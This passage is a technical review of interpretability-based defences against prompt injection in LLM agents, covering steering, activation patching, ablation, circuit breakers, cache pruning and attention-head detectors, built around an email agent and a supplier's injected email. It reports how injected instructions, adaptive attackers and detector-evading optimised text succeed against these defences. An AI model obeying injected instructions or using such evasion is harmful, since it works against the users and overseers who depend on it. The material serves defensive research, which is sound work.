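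The direction seems to track authority more than source. When the user had told the agent to follow a document, the pattern that d captures was weak or absent in the document's instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, all the attacks that succeeded despite the defence occurred in tasks of this kind, which made up 36 of the 180 cases.

Random vectors of matched size had part of the same effect. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, attack success was 2.6% with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random one, though a comparison across six random vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Two random vectors also reduced ordinary task completion more than the fitted one did, so much of the performance loss comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. The loss is larger when the agent has to reason about the steered text. In that setting, multiple-choice accuracy on gpt-oss-20b fell by 10.8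 percentage points.

Against an attacker that rewrote its injections up to six times, steering cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Russinovich also tested Dong and colleagues' probe-triggered reasoning passage on gpt-oss-20b. It reduced the same attacker's success rate to 14.3%, but the agent kept only 78.0% of its ordinary performance, compared with 90.6% for steering in the matched test.

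Steering did worse against attacks that leave the user's task in place and change one detail of it. For example, the employee might ask the agent to enter a delivery date in the calendar, and the supplier's email might contain a false one. A search over 24 wordings found one that worked in 13 of 18 such samples, compared with 3 of 18 for attacks meant to make the agent call a different tool. Probes on the injected text could not predict whether the model would adopt the false detail (AUROC 0.527). Probes at the point where the model wrote the detail predicted this with an AUROC of 0.824–0.903, but steering there made no measurable difference. By then the model had usually quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning, so the false detail reached the final step as the model's own text.

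## Patching activations to find where an injected instruction takes effect

In activation patching, researchers copy a state from one run of a model into another, layer by layer, to find where the copy changes what the model does. Unlike steering, this doesn't require them to choose a direction first. Two studies from autumn 2026 used the method on prompt injection. In both, a probe could recognise an attack, or tell a command from quoted data, many layers before a patch to the prompt's last token had much effect. Part of that delay comes from how transformers move information and would appear whether or not the model tracks sources.

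### Putting an average refusal into a complying run

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to act as a customer-service agent that discusses only its company's products. They sent it 300 test queries, including open attacks on those instructions and attacks hidden in plausible stories. They used keywords to label each run as complying or resisting, and checked the labels with a second model.

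For each run in which the model complied with the injected instruction, they replaced the activation of the prompt's last token at one layer with the average activation at the same layer and token position in runs that resisted, then let the model continue. The flip rate is the share of complying runs that resisted after this replacement. In further runs, they replaced only what the layer's attention step or its MLP step adds to the residual stream.

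| Layer | Whole state | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

The flip rate rose sharply from layer 19 and peaked at layer 24. Wen and colleagues repeated the sweep on four more models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best patches were 63–91% of the way through the networks and reversed 77–92% of the complying runs. No model responded much to patches in the first 44% of its layers. The flip rate still rose late when the output was sampled randomly and when a harmless exchange came before the attack.

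A linear probe, by contrast, could tell attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The early success probably reflects vocabulary, since a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of attacks in which digits replaced some of the letters. Attacks and ordinary questions were also perfectly separable at layer 1 (AUROC 1.00) in the version of Qwen3-4B without instruction training, although that version complied with 65% of the attacks, compared with 28% for the trained version. All the attacks came in user messages, so the probe could not have learned to tell sources apart.

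### Why the effect comes late

In the early layers, the last token's activation contains little information from the rest of the prompt. After a patch there, later layers can still read the injected instruction from its own tokens, which the patch doesn't change. A sweep over the last token would therefore show small effects in the early layers even if the model had determined how to treat the instruction by layer 5 and stored the result at other tokens.

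Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove two results that make this precise. For two prompts of the same length, copying the states of every token at any one layer from the first run into the second changes the output exactly as much as replacing the prompt itself, because everything after that layer depends on the prompt only through those states. After the final layer, copying the last token's state alone has the same effect, since the model computes the next token from that state. Copying a single run's states at every position would therefore show full control at layer 1, and copying only the last token's state must show it by the final layer. An average of many runs need not behave exactly like any one of them, but the same reasoning explains most of the curve's shape. The sweep does measure the depth at which the last token comes to hold the outcome.

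A patch can also work at layers that did not compute the signal it changes. If one layer writes a signal into the residual stream and the next ten pass it on, replacing the whole state at any of those ten would change the output. In the table, replacing the whole state at layer 24 gave 90.5%, while replacing only what its attention step or its MLP step adds gave 21.4% in each case. If layer 24 computed the outcome, replacing what those steps add should have much of the effect of replacing the whole state. Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the signal had arrived from earlier layers, and they call layer 24 a leverage point rather than a computation site. Their experiment does not show where the model decides, which is the question in their paper's title.

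### What the average carries

Any large change to the activations might stop an attack, as a random one did in Mogford's small patching test. The best control used prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated samples, so the text was the same for both outcomes. The table shows the probability of resisting after different patches at layer 24.

| State put in at layer 24 | Probability of resisting |
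|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Average of resisting runs | 0.93 |
| A resisting run with matching content | 0.87 |
| Average of complying runs | 0.54 |
| Random vector of matched size | 0.15 |

The random vector made resistance rarer, perhaps because the disturbed output no longer contained a recognisable refusal, so disturbance is a poor explanation for the effect of the resisting average. But the complying average had little effect. If the state at layer 24 determined whether the model obeyed or resisted, the complying average should have lowered the probability of resistance well below 0.57. At layers 28 to 32, the complying average even began to make the model resist.

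The patch may simply insert the start of a refusal. In this scenario, the agent resists by declining and redirecting the customer, so the resisting runs should begin in much the same way. Wen and colleagues converted intermediate activations into word probabilities and compared a word of agreement with a word of apology. The gap between the two emerged around layers 23 to 25. Their controls did not include a donor state averaged from ordinary refusals, such as those of an agent turning down an off-topic question. If that average worked equally well, the patch would carry no information about attacks or their source. The difference matters for the email agent because it should summarize the supplier's email, not refuse.

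A few directions reproduce most of the effect. Wen and colleagues projected the change onto the directions along which the activations vary most and added only that part. On Qwen3-4B, eight directions out of 2,560 dimensions gave a flip rate of 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the full change. The figures were 80.2% and 87.7% on the 14-billion-parameter model, and 72.5% and 81.3% on the 32-billion-parameter model. In a slightly different version of the test on Qwen3-4B, eight fitted directions gave a flip rate of 85.7%, while eight random directions gave 38.1% with a change of the same size. A shared opening phrase could also produce a low-dimensional difference, so these results don't establish what the directions encode.

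### Varied attacks, documents and agents

The flip rate depended heavily on the attacks and on the runs used to compute the average resisting state. Each row of the table compares that state with a random vector at the same layer. All but the last two tests used Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Average resisting state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in stories, layer 30 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Varied attacks from two public collections, layer 24 | 12.2% | 1.1% |
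| BIPIA attacks, placed in user messages, layer 24 | 69.6% | 13.0% |
| Gandalf attacks, layer 24 | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Instructions inside retrieved text, layer 36 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Tool-using agent (Mistral 7B), layer 16 | 28% | 31% |
| Mixture-of-experts model (Qwen3-30B-A3B), layer 21 | 6% | 4% |

The average activation used on the hidden attacks came from open attacks that the model had resisted, so its effect carried over to a kind of attack that was not included in the average. But an average from harmless questions also stopped 42.1% of the hidden attacks, and a control using a random vector of the same size would not reveal this.

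The 12.2% rate on the varied public attacks represents 11 of 90 runs. Wen and colleagues tested whether the donors caused the drop by taking the average from the same two collections, and the average from the customer-service attacks did better (18.9%). They attribute the drop to the range of phrasings. The peak was still at layer 24, but the rate stayed near 10% from there to the last layer, so this is weak support for a stable location.

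The retrieved-text test is the closest to the supplier's email, although the text sat inside the user message, without a tool tag. It covered 300 topics, and the model complied with 150 of the 600 prompts. Patching in the average resisting state did no better than patching in a random vector. In a separate pilot with 44 complying runs, Wen and colleagues instead patched in the average from resisted open attacks, which flipped 95.5% of them at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for the pilot's own average. They conclude that the later layers process both kinds of attack alike and that differences in topic had blurred the retrieved-text average.

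The patch may instead insert a refusal, which would also explain both numbers. A model that resists an order in a document may go on to answer the user's question, and answers on 300 topics have no common opening to average. The open attacks supply a clean refusal, and patching it into the last token may well make the model refuse whatever it has read. The patched outputs were coherent refusals, which fits this explanation. Running the same patch on retrieved text without an injection would distinguish the two explanations.

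In tool-using agents, a probe detected injected tool results perfectly from the first layer, but patching a single token failed at the end of the prompt and at the point where the agent wrote the attacker's action. Probes for whether the agent would comply reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on AgentDojo. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the best flip rate was 21%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the outcome is then spread over many generated tokens. In the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, patching had barely more effect than the control. Many current agents reason at length and some use mixtures of experts, so the strongest results come from the models that least resemble these agents.

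### A detector at the layer where patching works

Wen and colleagues predicted that the layer where intervening has the most effect would also be the best place to detect attacks. They trained a classifier on the activations and tested it against 100 harmless queries written with attack-like vocabulary. At layer 24 it had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a commercial text classifier. It also caught all the attacks under each of five kinds of disguise.

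This is less convincing as evidence about the mechanism, because detection did not rise and fall with the effect of patching. The AUROC was 0.888 at layer 1, where patching did almost nothing, and 0.892 at layer 36, where patching reversed 88.1% of complying runs. Detection and the effect of patching both happened to be high at layer 24. A middle-to-late layer could be good for detection just because the model has processed the meaning of the text by then and has not yet turned it into a next word.

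The detector also weakened against an attacker who knew about it. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, it caught every plain attack, but only 48% after an attacker with access to the model's weights optimised extra text to lower the detector's score while keeping the model compliant. The same text barely affected the commercial classifier, which went from catching 62.5% of attacks to 60.0%. The exposure probes described earlier never faced an attack optimised against them, so their near-perfect scores may be equally fragile.

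### The same command as an instruction and as data

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of a command's status before patching it. They wrote user messages in which the same command, such as a sum to calculate, was either a request to execute or a note to summarise. Each version appeared with and without quotation marks. Sixty commands and six sets of paraphrases gave 1,440 prompts for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

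They call the property they varied "source role", but the source, channel and role tag are the same in all these messages, and only the authority of the command changes. The email agent faces the same situation when the employee quotes a command for translation.

The probe read the last token before the model's reply. In the hardest test, Yu and colleagues reversed the link between status and quotation marks from training to testing, so a probe relying on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 for Qwen and 0.918 for Llama. Format can't explain this result, because a classifier given only lengths, positions, punctuation and format scored 0.508. A probe with shuffled labels scored about 0.50.

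The wording of the request could still explain at least part of the probe's accuracy, because the baseline contained no words. Kale and Vishwanath's word counter shows how well a classifier can do on this kind of task using vocabulary alone. The probe is unlikely to have relied on a few memorised verbs, since its AUROC was still 0.951 and 0.943 when whole sets of paraphrases were held out. But at the last token before the reply, the model is about to either write a summary or carry out the command, depending on what it was asked to do, so the probe could be detecting the coming output rather than a judgement about the command.

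### A direction that also chooses between tools

Yu and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for commands as data from the average for commands as instructions. They call the result the role direction; this report calls it the instruction–data direction and uses d for the version scaled to length one. They tested it on 100 pairs of other prompts. In each pair, one user asked about the weather and another asked for a calculation, and the model had to name the right tool. At the last token, they copied from the weather run into the calculation run either the whole activation, only its component along d, or only the remainder. If Δ is the weather run's activation minus the calculation run's, the patch along d adds (d·Δ) d.

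The shift is the change in the model's preference for the weather tool over the calculator, measured in logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities). A flip means the weather tool scored higher than the calculator.

| Layer | Shift, whole state | Shift, along d | Shift, remainder | Flips, along d | Flips, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0% | 0% |
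| 16 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 34.42 | 28.51 | 5.23 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 41.05 | 33.26 | 6.81 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 47.11 | 38.64 | 7.52 | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues report that status becomes readable at an earlier layer than the one where an edit along d starts to have a strong effect. But up to layer 16, copying the whole state at that token did not work either, so the gap is a property of the token position and is not specific to information about instructions and data.

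Patching along d produced about 80% of the full effect, so the weather and calculation runs must differ along d, and moving along d must change which tool the model names. This would not happen if d represented only whether a command is an instruction or data. Both users gave a legitimate instruction, so the two runs would lie at the same point along d, d·Δ would be about zero, and the patch would change nothing.

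One explanation is that d mostly represents what the model is about to write. In the prompts that defined d, instructions led to one kind of output and data to another. Weather and calculation requests also lead to different outputs. The example Yu and colleagues give is a calculation, and if calculations were common among the 60 commands, d could partly separate cases where the model is about to calculate from cases where it is about to do something else.

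The overlap does not have to be large. For small changes, the effect of a patch along d is

effect = (w·d)(d·Δ)

where w is the direction that raises the preference for the weather tool fastest. The effect of the whole state is w·Δ. Suppose that w and Δ are 80° apart. That is about the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output on tasks with two answers, though in other models. Then d could produce 81% of the full effect with a cosine of only about 0.38 to each of them. About three-quarters of its squared length could lie outside the plane that contains w and Δ, and could represent anything, including authority. The result therefore doesn't show that d fails to encode instructions against data, but it does show that d is not specific to that distinction.

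A specific test would keep the command the same and change only whether the request is to execute or summarise it. Copying the activation's component along d from the execute run into the summarise run should make the model execute the command. The same patch should not change which of two authorised tools the model chooses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their donor and recipient runs differ in tool, not role, and that the patch does not show how the unmodified model uses the direction.

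### Patches that create their own effect

Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand to illustrate the problem mentioned earlier, in which a patch along one direction switches on an idle pathway. From an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third, so it returns x. Only the third number carries the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

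Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input, but the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The output changed because the patch took the difference between the runs in the first number, which has no effect on the output, and used it to change the second, which is 0 for every input when the model runs unpatched.

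They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would change the answer. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. They found even stronger directions of this kind after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so such directions can exist even when the weights have learned nothing about names.

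The same problem affects edits to a model's knowledge. Makelov and colleagues show that certain small weight changes that overwrite a fact are nearly equivalent to patches of this kind. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test of removing the unread part to the third number in the small network, which does carry the input. Only 20% of its effect survives, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer too. In their view, distributed representations often include parts that the next layer ignores, and a patch that exposes this reveals a fact about the network. They also note that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at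 most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything.

The objection weakens that one test, but the comparison with the whole activation remains valid. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose patching the whole activation as the standard reference, because this involves no training and can transfer only what the network computed at that point. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training a direction for the largest possible effect favours such parts.

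By this measure, the tool-choice patches of Yu and colleagues look sound. At layers 18 to 22, the effects of patching the two parts add up to about 98% of the effect of patching the whole state, and the effect of the part along d never exceeds that of the whole. Yu and colleagues also computed the direction as a difference of averages rather than training it to produce an effect, and they patched the residual stream at the last token, which no later signal at that position can bypass. Makelov and colleagues consider such sites less prone to the problem. The tool result is thus probably a real effect of the direction, not an artefact of an idle pathway, but the direction's meaning is unclear, and comparing effect sizes cannot determine it.

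Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce states unlike any that the model reaches by itself. In one invented network, they add the average difference between class A and class B to the two possible states of class B. The network then classifies both as class A, but one of them only because the addition switches on a unit that is silent for every natural member of either class. This unit stays off if the patched state is first moved back among the natural states of class A.

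Such a departure is not always harmful, since it may not affect later layers. But a patch can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. The average that Wen and colleagues inserted may be a state that Qwen never reaches, so the patch's success alone does not show that the model's own refusals use the same mechanism.

### Edits during agent runs

Yu and colleagues also swapped whole states between runs of Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo's Slack application. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and form of tool output, but the agent obeyed the injection in one and ignored it in the other. At layer 20 of 28, putting the obeying run's state into the resisting run raised attack success to 65.4%. The reverse swap lowered attack success in the obeying runs to 15.2%. Random directions, random states and patches at other tokens gave attack success of 5.6–7.5% in the resisting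 runs.

This is better evidence than the customer-service patches because the swap works in both directions and the harder direction has strong controls. It also seems at odds with the failure of one-token patches in the agents of Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues used a different model and took their donor activations from an average of many runs, while Yu and colleagues used matched single runs, so the choice of donors may explain the difference. But the swap carries everything in the state, including whichever tool the agent was about to call, so it shows where the coming action is represented but not why the agent chose it.

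For edits without a donor run, Yu and colleagues computed the average state of obeying runs minus that of resisting ones, scaled to length one. Calling this the outcome direction, o, the edit is

h′ = h − λ · max(0, o·h − m) · o

where m is the average position of harmless prompts along o. With λ = 1, a state that lies 1 unit above m returns to m. The main AgentDojo tests used λ = 32, which sends it to 31 units below. The edit is therefore a very strong push, applied only to states on the suspicious side.

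Where they applied it mattered a great deal. The table gives attack success on 96 runs for each model.

| Edited tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| A random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

On Qwen, the edit at the last token stopped 51 attacks and caused none. Editing the injected text stopped slightly more, although a probe scored highest on the last token (0.972, compared with 0.842 on the injected text).

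When Yu and colleagues moved the one-token edit from layer 20 to layer 24, attack success went back up from 31.3% to 54.2%. Nearly all of the increase came from longer runs. In runs that had reached a third step, attack success rose from 38.6% to 84.1%, about the level without any edit. In one-step runs it barely changed, from 22.5% to 25.0%. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 kept attack success at 32.3%, and editing one token at both layers 20 and 22 brought it to 27.1%. The injected text stays in the context, so later layers can read it again after an edit to a single token. Attention to the markers around the tool output rose from 0.312 to 0.445 between layers 20 and 24, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether this caused the rise in attack success.

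### Transfer between channels

On a larger set of 240 Slack attacks, the instruction–data direction from the controlled prompts hardly reduced attack success, which was 33.8%, compared with 34.6% without an edit and 34.2% with a random direction. The outcome direction from other Slack runs lowered it to 21.2%. The random control is weaker than it seems, because the formula scales each edit by how far a state stands out along the direction, and states probably stand out less along a random one. Still, the direction that represented a command's status in controlled prompts did not control whether an agent obeyed, which is the study's clearest evidence that detecting a command's authority and changing the model's behaviour need different directions.

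Outcome directions did not transfer well either. Yu and colleagues call each external setting a "channel", including Slack, an office application and the agent's stored memory, although in AgentDojo text from Slack and the office application arrives as tool output. In one comparison, they tested the main direction from each application on the other.

| Direction used | Attack success in Slack | Attack success in the office application |
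|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| From the same application | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| From the other application | 32.2% | 30.5% |

Directions from controlled tool outputs and from stored memory showed the same pattern. The tool-output direction cut attack success on its own test from 85.2% to 15.4% and hardly affected attack success on Slack or memory. The memory direction cut the success rate of attacks through memory from 62.4% to 18.5% and had little effect on attacks through tool outputs.

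Reading a command's status from the activations seemed to depend less on the channel than editing did. A probe trained on examples from three channels scored 0.972, and it still scored 0.958 after Yu and colleagues removed the directions that identify the channel, so it was not just recognising where the text came from. But they trained the probe on all three channels together, whereas each edit came from only one. A fair comparison would train the probe on Slack and test it on memory.

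The edit coped better with new wording than with a new application, as long as the attack stayed recognisable. When Yu and colleagues left out one family of attacks while computing a direction and then tested on that family, 70–75% of the protection remained. Disguising the attacks weakened the protection more. The direction from controlled tool outputs cut the success rate of direct attacks from 85.1% to 8.5%, but that of attacks that concealed their meaning only from 74.2% to 62.1%. On Llama, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. A firm that fitted such an edit to its Slack messages would need new examples before relying on it for the supplier's email, and again whenever attackers changed their style.

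## Ablation and circuit breaking

Ablation can test whether a model needs a component or direction, whereas steering and patching can show that changing a state changes what the model does. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention step. If the email agent stopped obeying the supplier when researchers switched off one head, the agent must have needed that head to obey, at least on those prompts. A successful patch can't establish that the head is needed, because the model may have other ways to reach the same output.

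### What removal can and cannot show

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because other components may compensate. Suppose the agent obeys an order whenever the total signal from its attention heads exceeds 2, and two heads each contribute 3. Removing either head leaves 3, so the agent still obeys, and a researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both leaves 0, and the agent stops obeying. A backup head might also contribute nothing until the first head is removed.

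An ablation that does change the output can mislead too. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes neurons that oppose a tendency the model learned in pretraining. Training on human feedback added the opposing signal, and removing the neurons lets the tendency return. Similarly, if an ablation made the agent obey instructions in more emails, the removed component might have reduced compliance in general without carrying any information about the source.

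The result also depends on how the researcher removes the component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including which token positions it covers and which value replaces the original. If the replacement is zero, the component may never normally produce that value, so the model can fail because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the information.

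### Cutting a few connections

"Circuit breaking" has two meanings. One is cutting a small number of a model's connections to stop a behaviour, which is how Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) used the term in *Circuit Breaking*. The behaviour they targeted was toxic text from GPT-2 Small. They treated the model as a graph of 158 nodes, mostly attention heads and MLPs, with 11,611 connections. Cutting a connection stops one component from receiving an earlier component's output, while all the other later components still receive it.

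Each connection has a weight w between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), and the receiving component gets

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

where v is the real output and μ is either zero or the average output. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + penalty for cuts

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The penalty grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then looks for a smaller set. At the end, every weight becomes 0 or 1.

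The table compares two sets of cuts with two kinds of retraining. Toxicity is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1, for the model's continuations of toxic prompts.

| Model | Toxicity | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
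| 84 connections set to their average | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Retrained on both kinds of text | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Retrained only to predict toxic text badly | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The toxicity in the last row is close to zero, which looks like control, but the model is damaged and can no longer predict ordinary text. The model retrained on both kinds of text seems to work normally until ordinary text follows something toxic. A defence for the email agent therefore needs testing on harmless emails that resemble attacks, as well as on ordinary ones.

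The cuts did little damage and made the model's own writing less toxic, but the model could still predict toxic text about as well as before. Li, Davies and Nadeau define removing a behaviour as producing a high loss on examples of it, so by their definition the cuts didn't remove the toxic behaviour. The number of cuts also doesn't measure the size of the toxic circuit, since it rose from 12 to 84 when the researchers changed the replacement value and slightly lowered α.

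### Diverting harmful states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used the term for a kind of training. Their method, representation rerouting, changes a model so that the internal states that would lead to harmful output become useless for producing it. It works as follows:

1. Collect a breaker set of harmful responses and a retain set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals.
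2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and add small trainable adapters to a second copy.
3. Run a harmful example xₛ through both copies and penalise any similarity between the original activation h and the new one h′: Lₛ = max(0, cos(h(xₛ), h′(xₛ))).
4. Run a retained example xᵣ through both and penalise any difference: Lᵣ = ‖h(xᵣ) − h′(xᵣ)‖.
5. At step t of T, adjust the adapters to reduce α(1 − t/2T)·Lₛ + α(t/2T)·Lᵣ.

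The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new activation is at a right angle to the old one. During training, the weight on this loss falls from α to α/2 while the weight on the retention loss rises from zero to α/2, so training first disrupts the harmful states and then increasingly prioritizes preserving everything else.

Compliance with harmful requests, averaged over nine attacks and a test without any attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. In a test with function calls, the method cut harmful calls by more than 80%, even when the software forced the reply to begin with a function's name.

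Reading the states gave much of the protection that rerouting them did. On Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues stopped the output whenever a linear probe detected harm, which cut compliance across five settings from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attacker in this comparison did not know about the probe.

The robustness claims soon weakened. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (July 2024), Schwinn modified an attack that changes the model's input vectors directly and reached a 100% success rate. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% and 15.7% for their version of the attack on the two models. A supplier who can only send text can't change input vectors, and Schwinn notes that the result might not carry over to ordinary attacks. But the models could evidently still produce the harmful content, so the training had made it harder to elicit but hadn't removed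 it.

### The same action from two sources

Zou and colleagues note as a limitation that rerouting targets content a model should never produce. The agent should not follow the supplier's order to delete the customer database, but it should carry out the same order from the employee. Training blocks the order from both of them if the breaker set includes database deletions, and from neither if it doesn't. Content-based removal helps only when an injection asks for something that nobody is allowed to have, such as malicious software.

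The training data also keep the method from distinguishing between input sources. Models that already refuse harmful requests rarely produce the harmful states needed for training, so Zou and colleagues removed many of the users' requests and kept only the harmful responses. This makes the protection independent of how an attacker phrases a request, but it also removes information about where the request came from.

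A source-based version could put deletions ordered by a supplier in the breaker set and deletions ordered by an employee in the retain set. Both losses can be satisfied only if the model's states differ between the two cases. They do differ, because attention brings in the context, and training could enlarge that difference. But training would also reward any other cue that separates the two sets, including wording and position. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found this problem in models fine-tuned against injection by more ordinary methods. Their rejection rate for harmless tasks placed at the end of a prompt rose from below 10% to as much as 90%.

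As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of representation rerouting against prompt injection. Russinovich lists circuit breakers among related defences but does not test them. The function-call test by Zou and colleagues did not involve prompt injection, because its harmful requests came directly from the user.

Cutting connections is more limited, because a cut can only remove information. It could make the model ignore the supplier's order and still follow the employee's only if the model already processed the two through partly different connections. A cut that did this on new wordings would therefore be strong evidence of causal separation.

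Researchers can also remove a whole source from the input. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe MELON, a defence that runs each step of an agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call without the request, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. Kim, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Armor*, similarly describe a successful injection as one in which the user's request loses its decisive influence. Such a test can treat the same deletion by an agent differently depending on who ordered it. It doesn't require the model to represent sources, but MELON doubles the computation.

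### Pruning the stored states of a document

Researchers can also limit an ablation to the untrusted text, relying on the software to identify which text that is. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which affects how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The software stores both in the KV cache. CachePrune, a defence from 2025, removes selected entries, or neurons, from the stored keys and values of the context, and leaves the employee's request intact. This is meant to let the model use the email as information without letting the email trigger a task.

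CachePrune chooses the neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to a loss that contrasts the response to the user with the response to the injection. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. No public implementation existed, so Russinovich rebuilt CachePrune, checked it in its original setting and then tested it on newer models. Russinovich also used the adaptive attacker in the table against steering.

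| Model | AgentDojo attacks, undefended | AgentDojo attacks, pruned | Adaptive attacks, undefended | Adaptive attacks, pruned | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.3% | 21.6% | 67.3% | 30.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 35.6% | 73.0% | 55.8% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 4.5% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 80.0% |

Pruning gave partial protection on all three models. It was weaker than Russinovich's steering on the first two, but did slightly better against the adaptive attacker on Llama. On gpt-oss-20b, some of the attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. In the other 140 cases, pruning cut successful attacks from 59 to 15. Pruning did little against attacks that change one detail of a legitimate action. A search over 24 wordings found one that worked in 17 of 18 samples, compared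 with all 18 without a defence.

CachePrune chooses which neurons to remove using a loss computed at the first token of the response, which is a weakness with reasoning models. In Russinovich's samples, the responses did not diverge until 4 to 36 tokens into the model's reasoning, so the loss was exactly zero and gave no indication of which neurons to remove.

The method selects neurons for their effect on the response, so they may not represent the source of the text. Pruning the same neurons while the model processes the employee's message would help to settle this. If the agent then ignored the employee too, the neurons would be involved in following instructions in general, and the defence would depend on source only because the software chooses which text to apply the pruning to. Pruning the same number of random neurons would show how much of the protection comes from disturbing the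 model, since disturbance accounted for part of the effect of steering.

### Attention heads that shift to the injected instruction

If a few heads carried an injection's influence, they would be natural targets for ablation. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked for such heads by measuring how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the original instruction. In some heads, this share falls sharply when the data contain an injection, and attention moves to the injected instruction. They select a head if

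(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, on normal data (N) and attack data (A). They used 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injection, and set k = 4. On Llama 3 8B this selected 0.3% of the heads, or about three out of 1,024. The average attention of the selected heads detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.986, while the average over all heads gave 0.821. Across five small models and two sets of short prompts, the AUROC was 0.97–1.00.

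Hung and colleagues attribute the model's obedience to this shift. Attacks that succeeded more often did draw more attention away from the instruction, but this is only a correlation. A head's attention weights add up to one, so any text that attracts attention takes it from something else, and the shift might accompany obedience without causing it. Switching off the selected heads would test this more directly, though other heads might compensate.

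*Diagnose, Localize, Align* analyzed attention, and the results suggested that heads mostly in the middle layers resolve instruction conflicts. It then trained adapters in only those layers, which improved compliance with the instruction hierarchy, by 5.60% in one test. As with patching, though, the layers where an intervention works may not be the ones where the unmodified model resolves a conflict.

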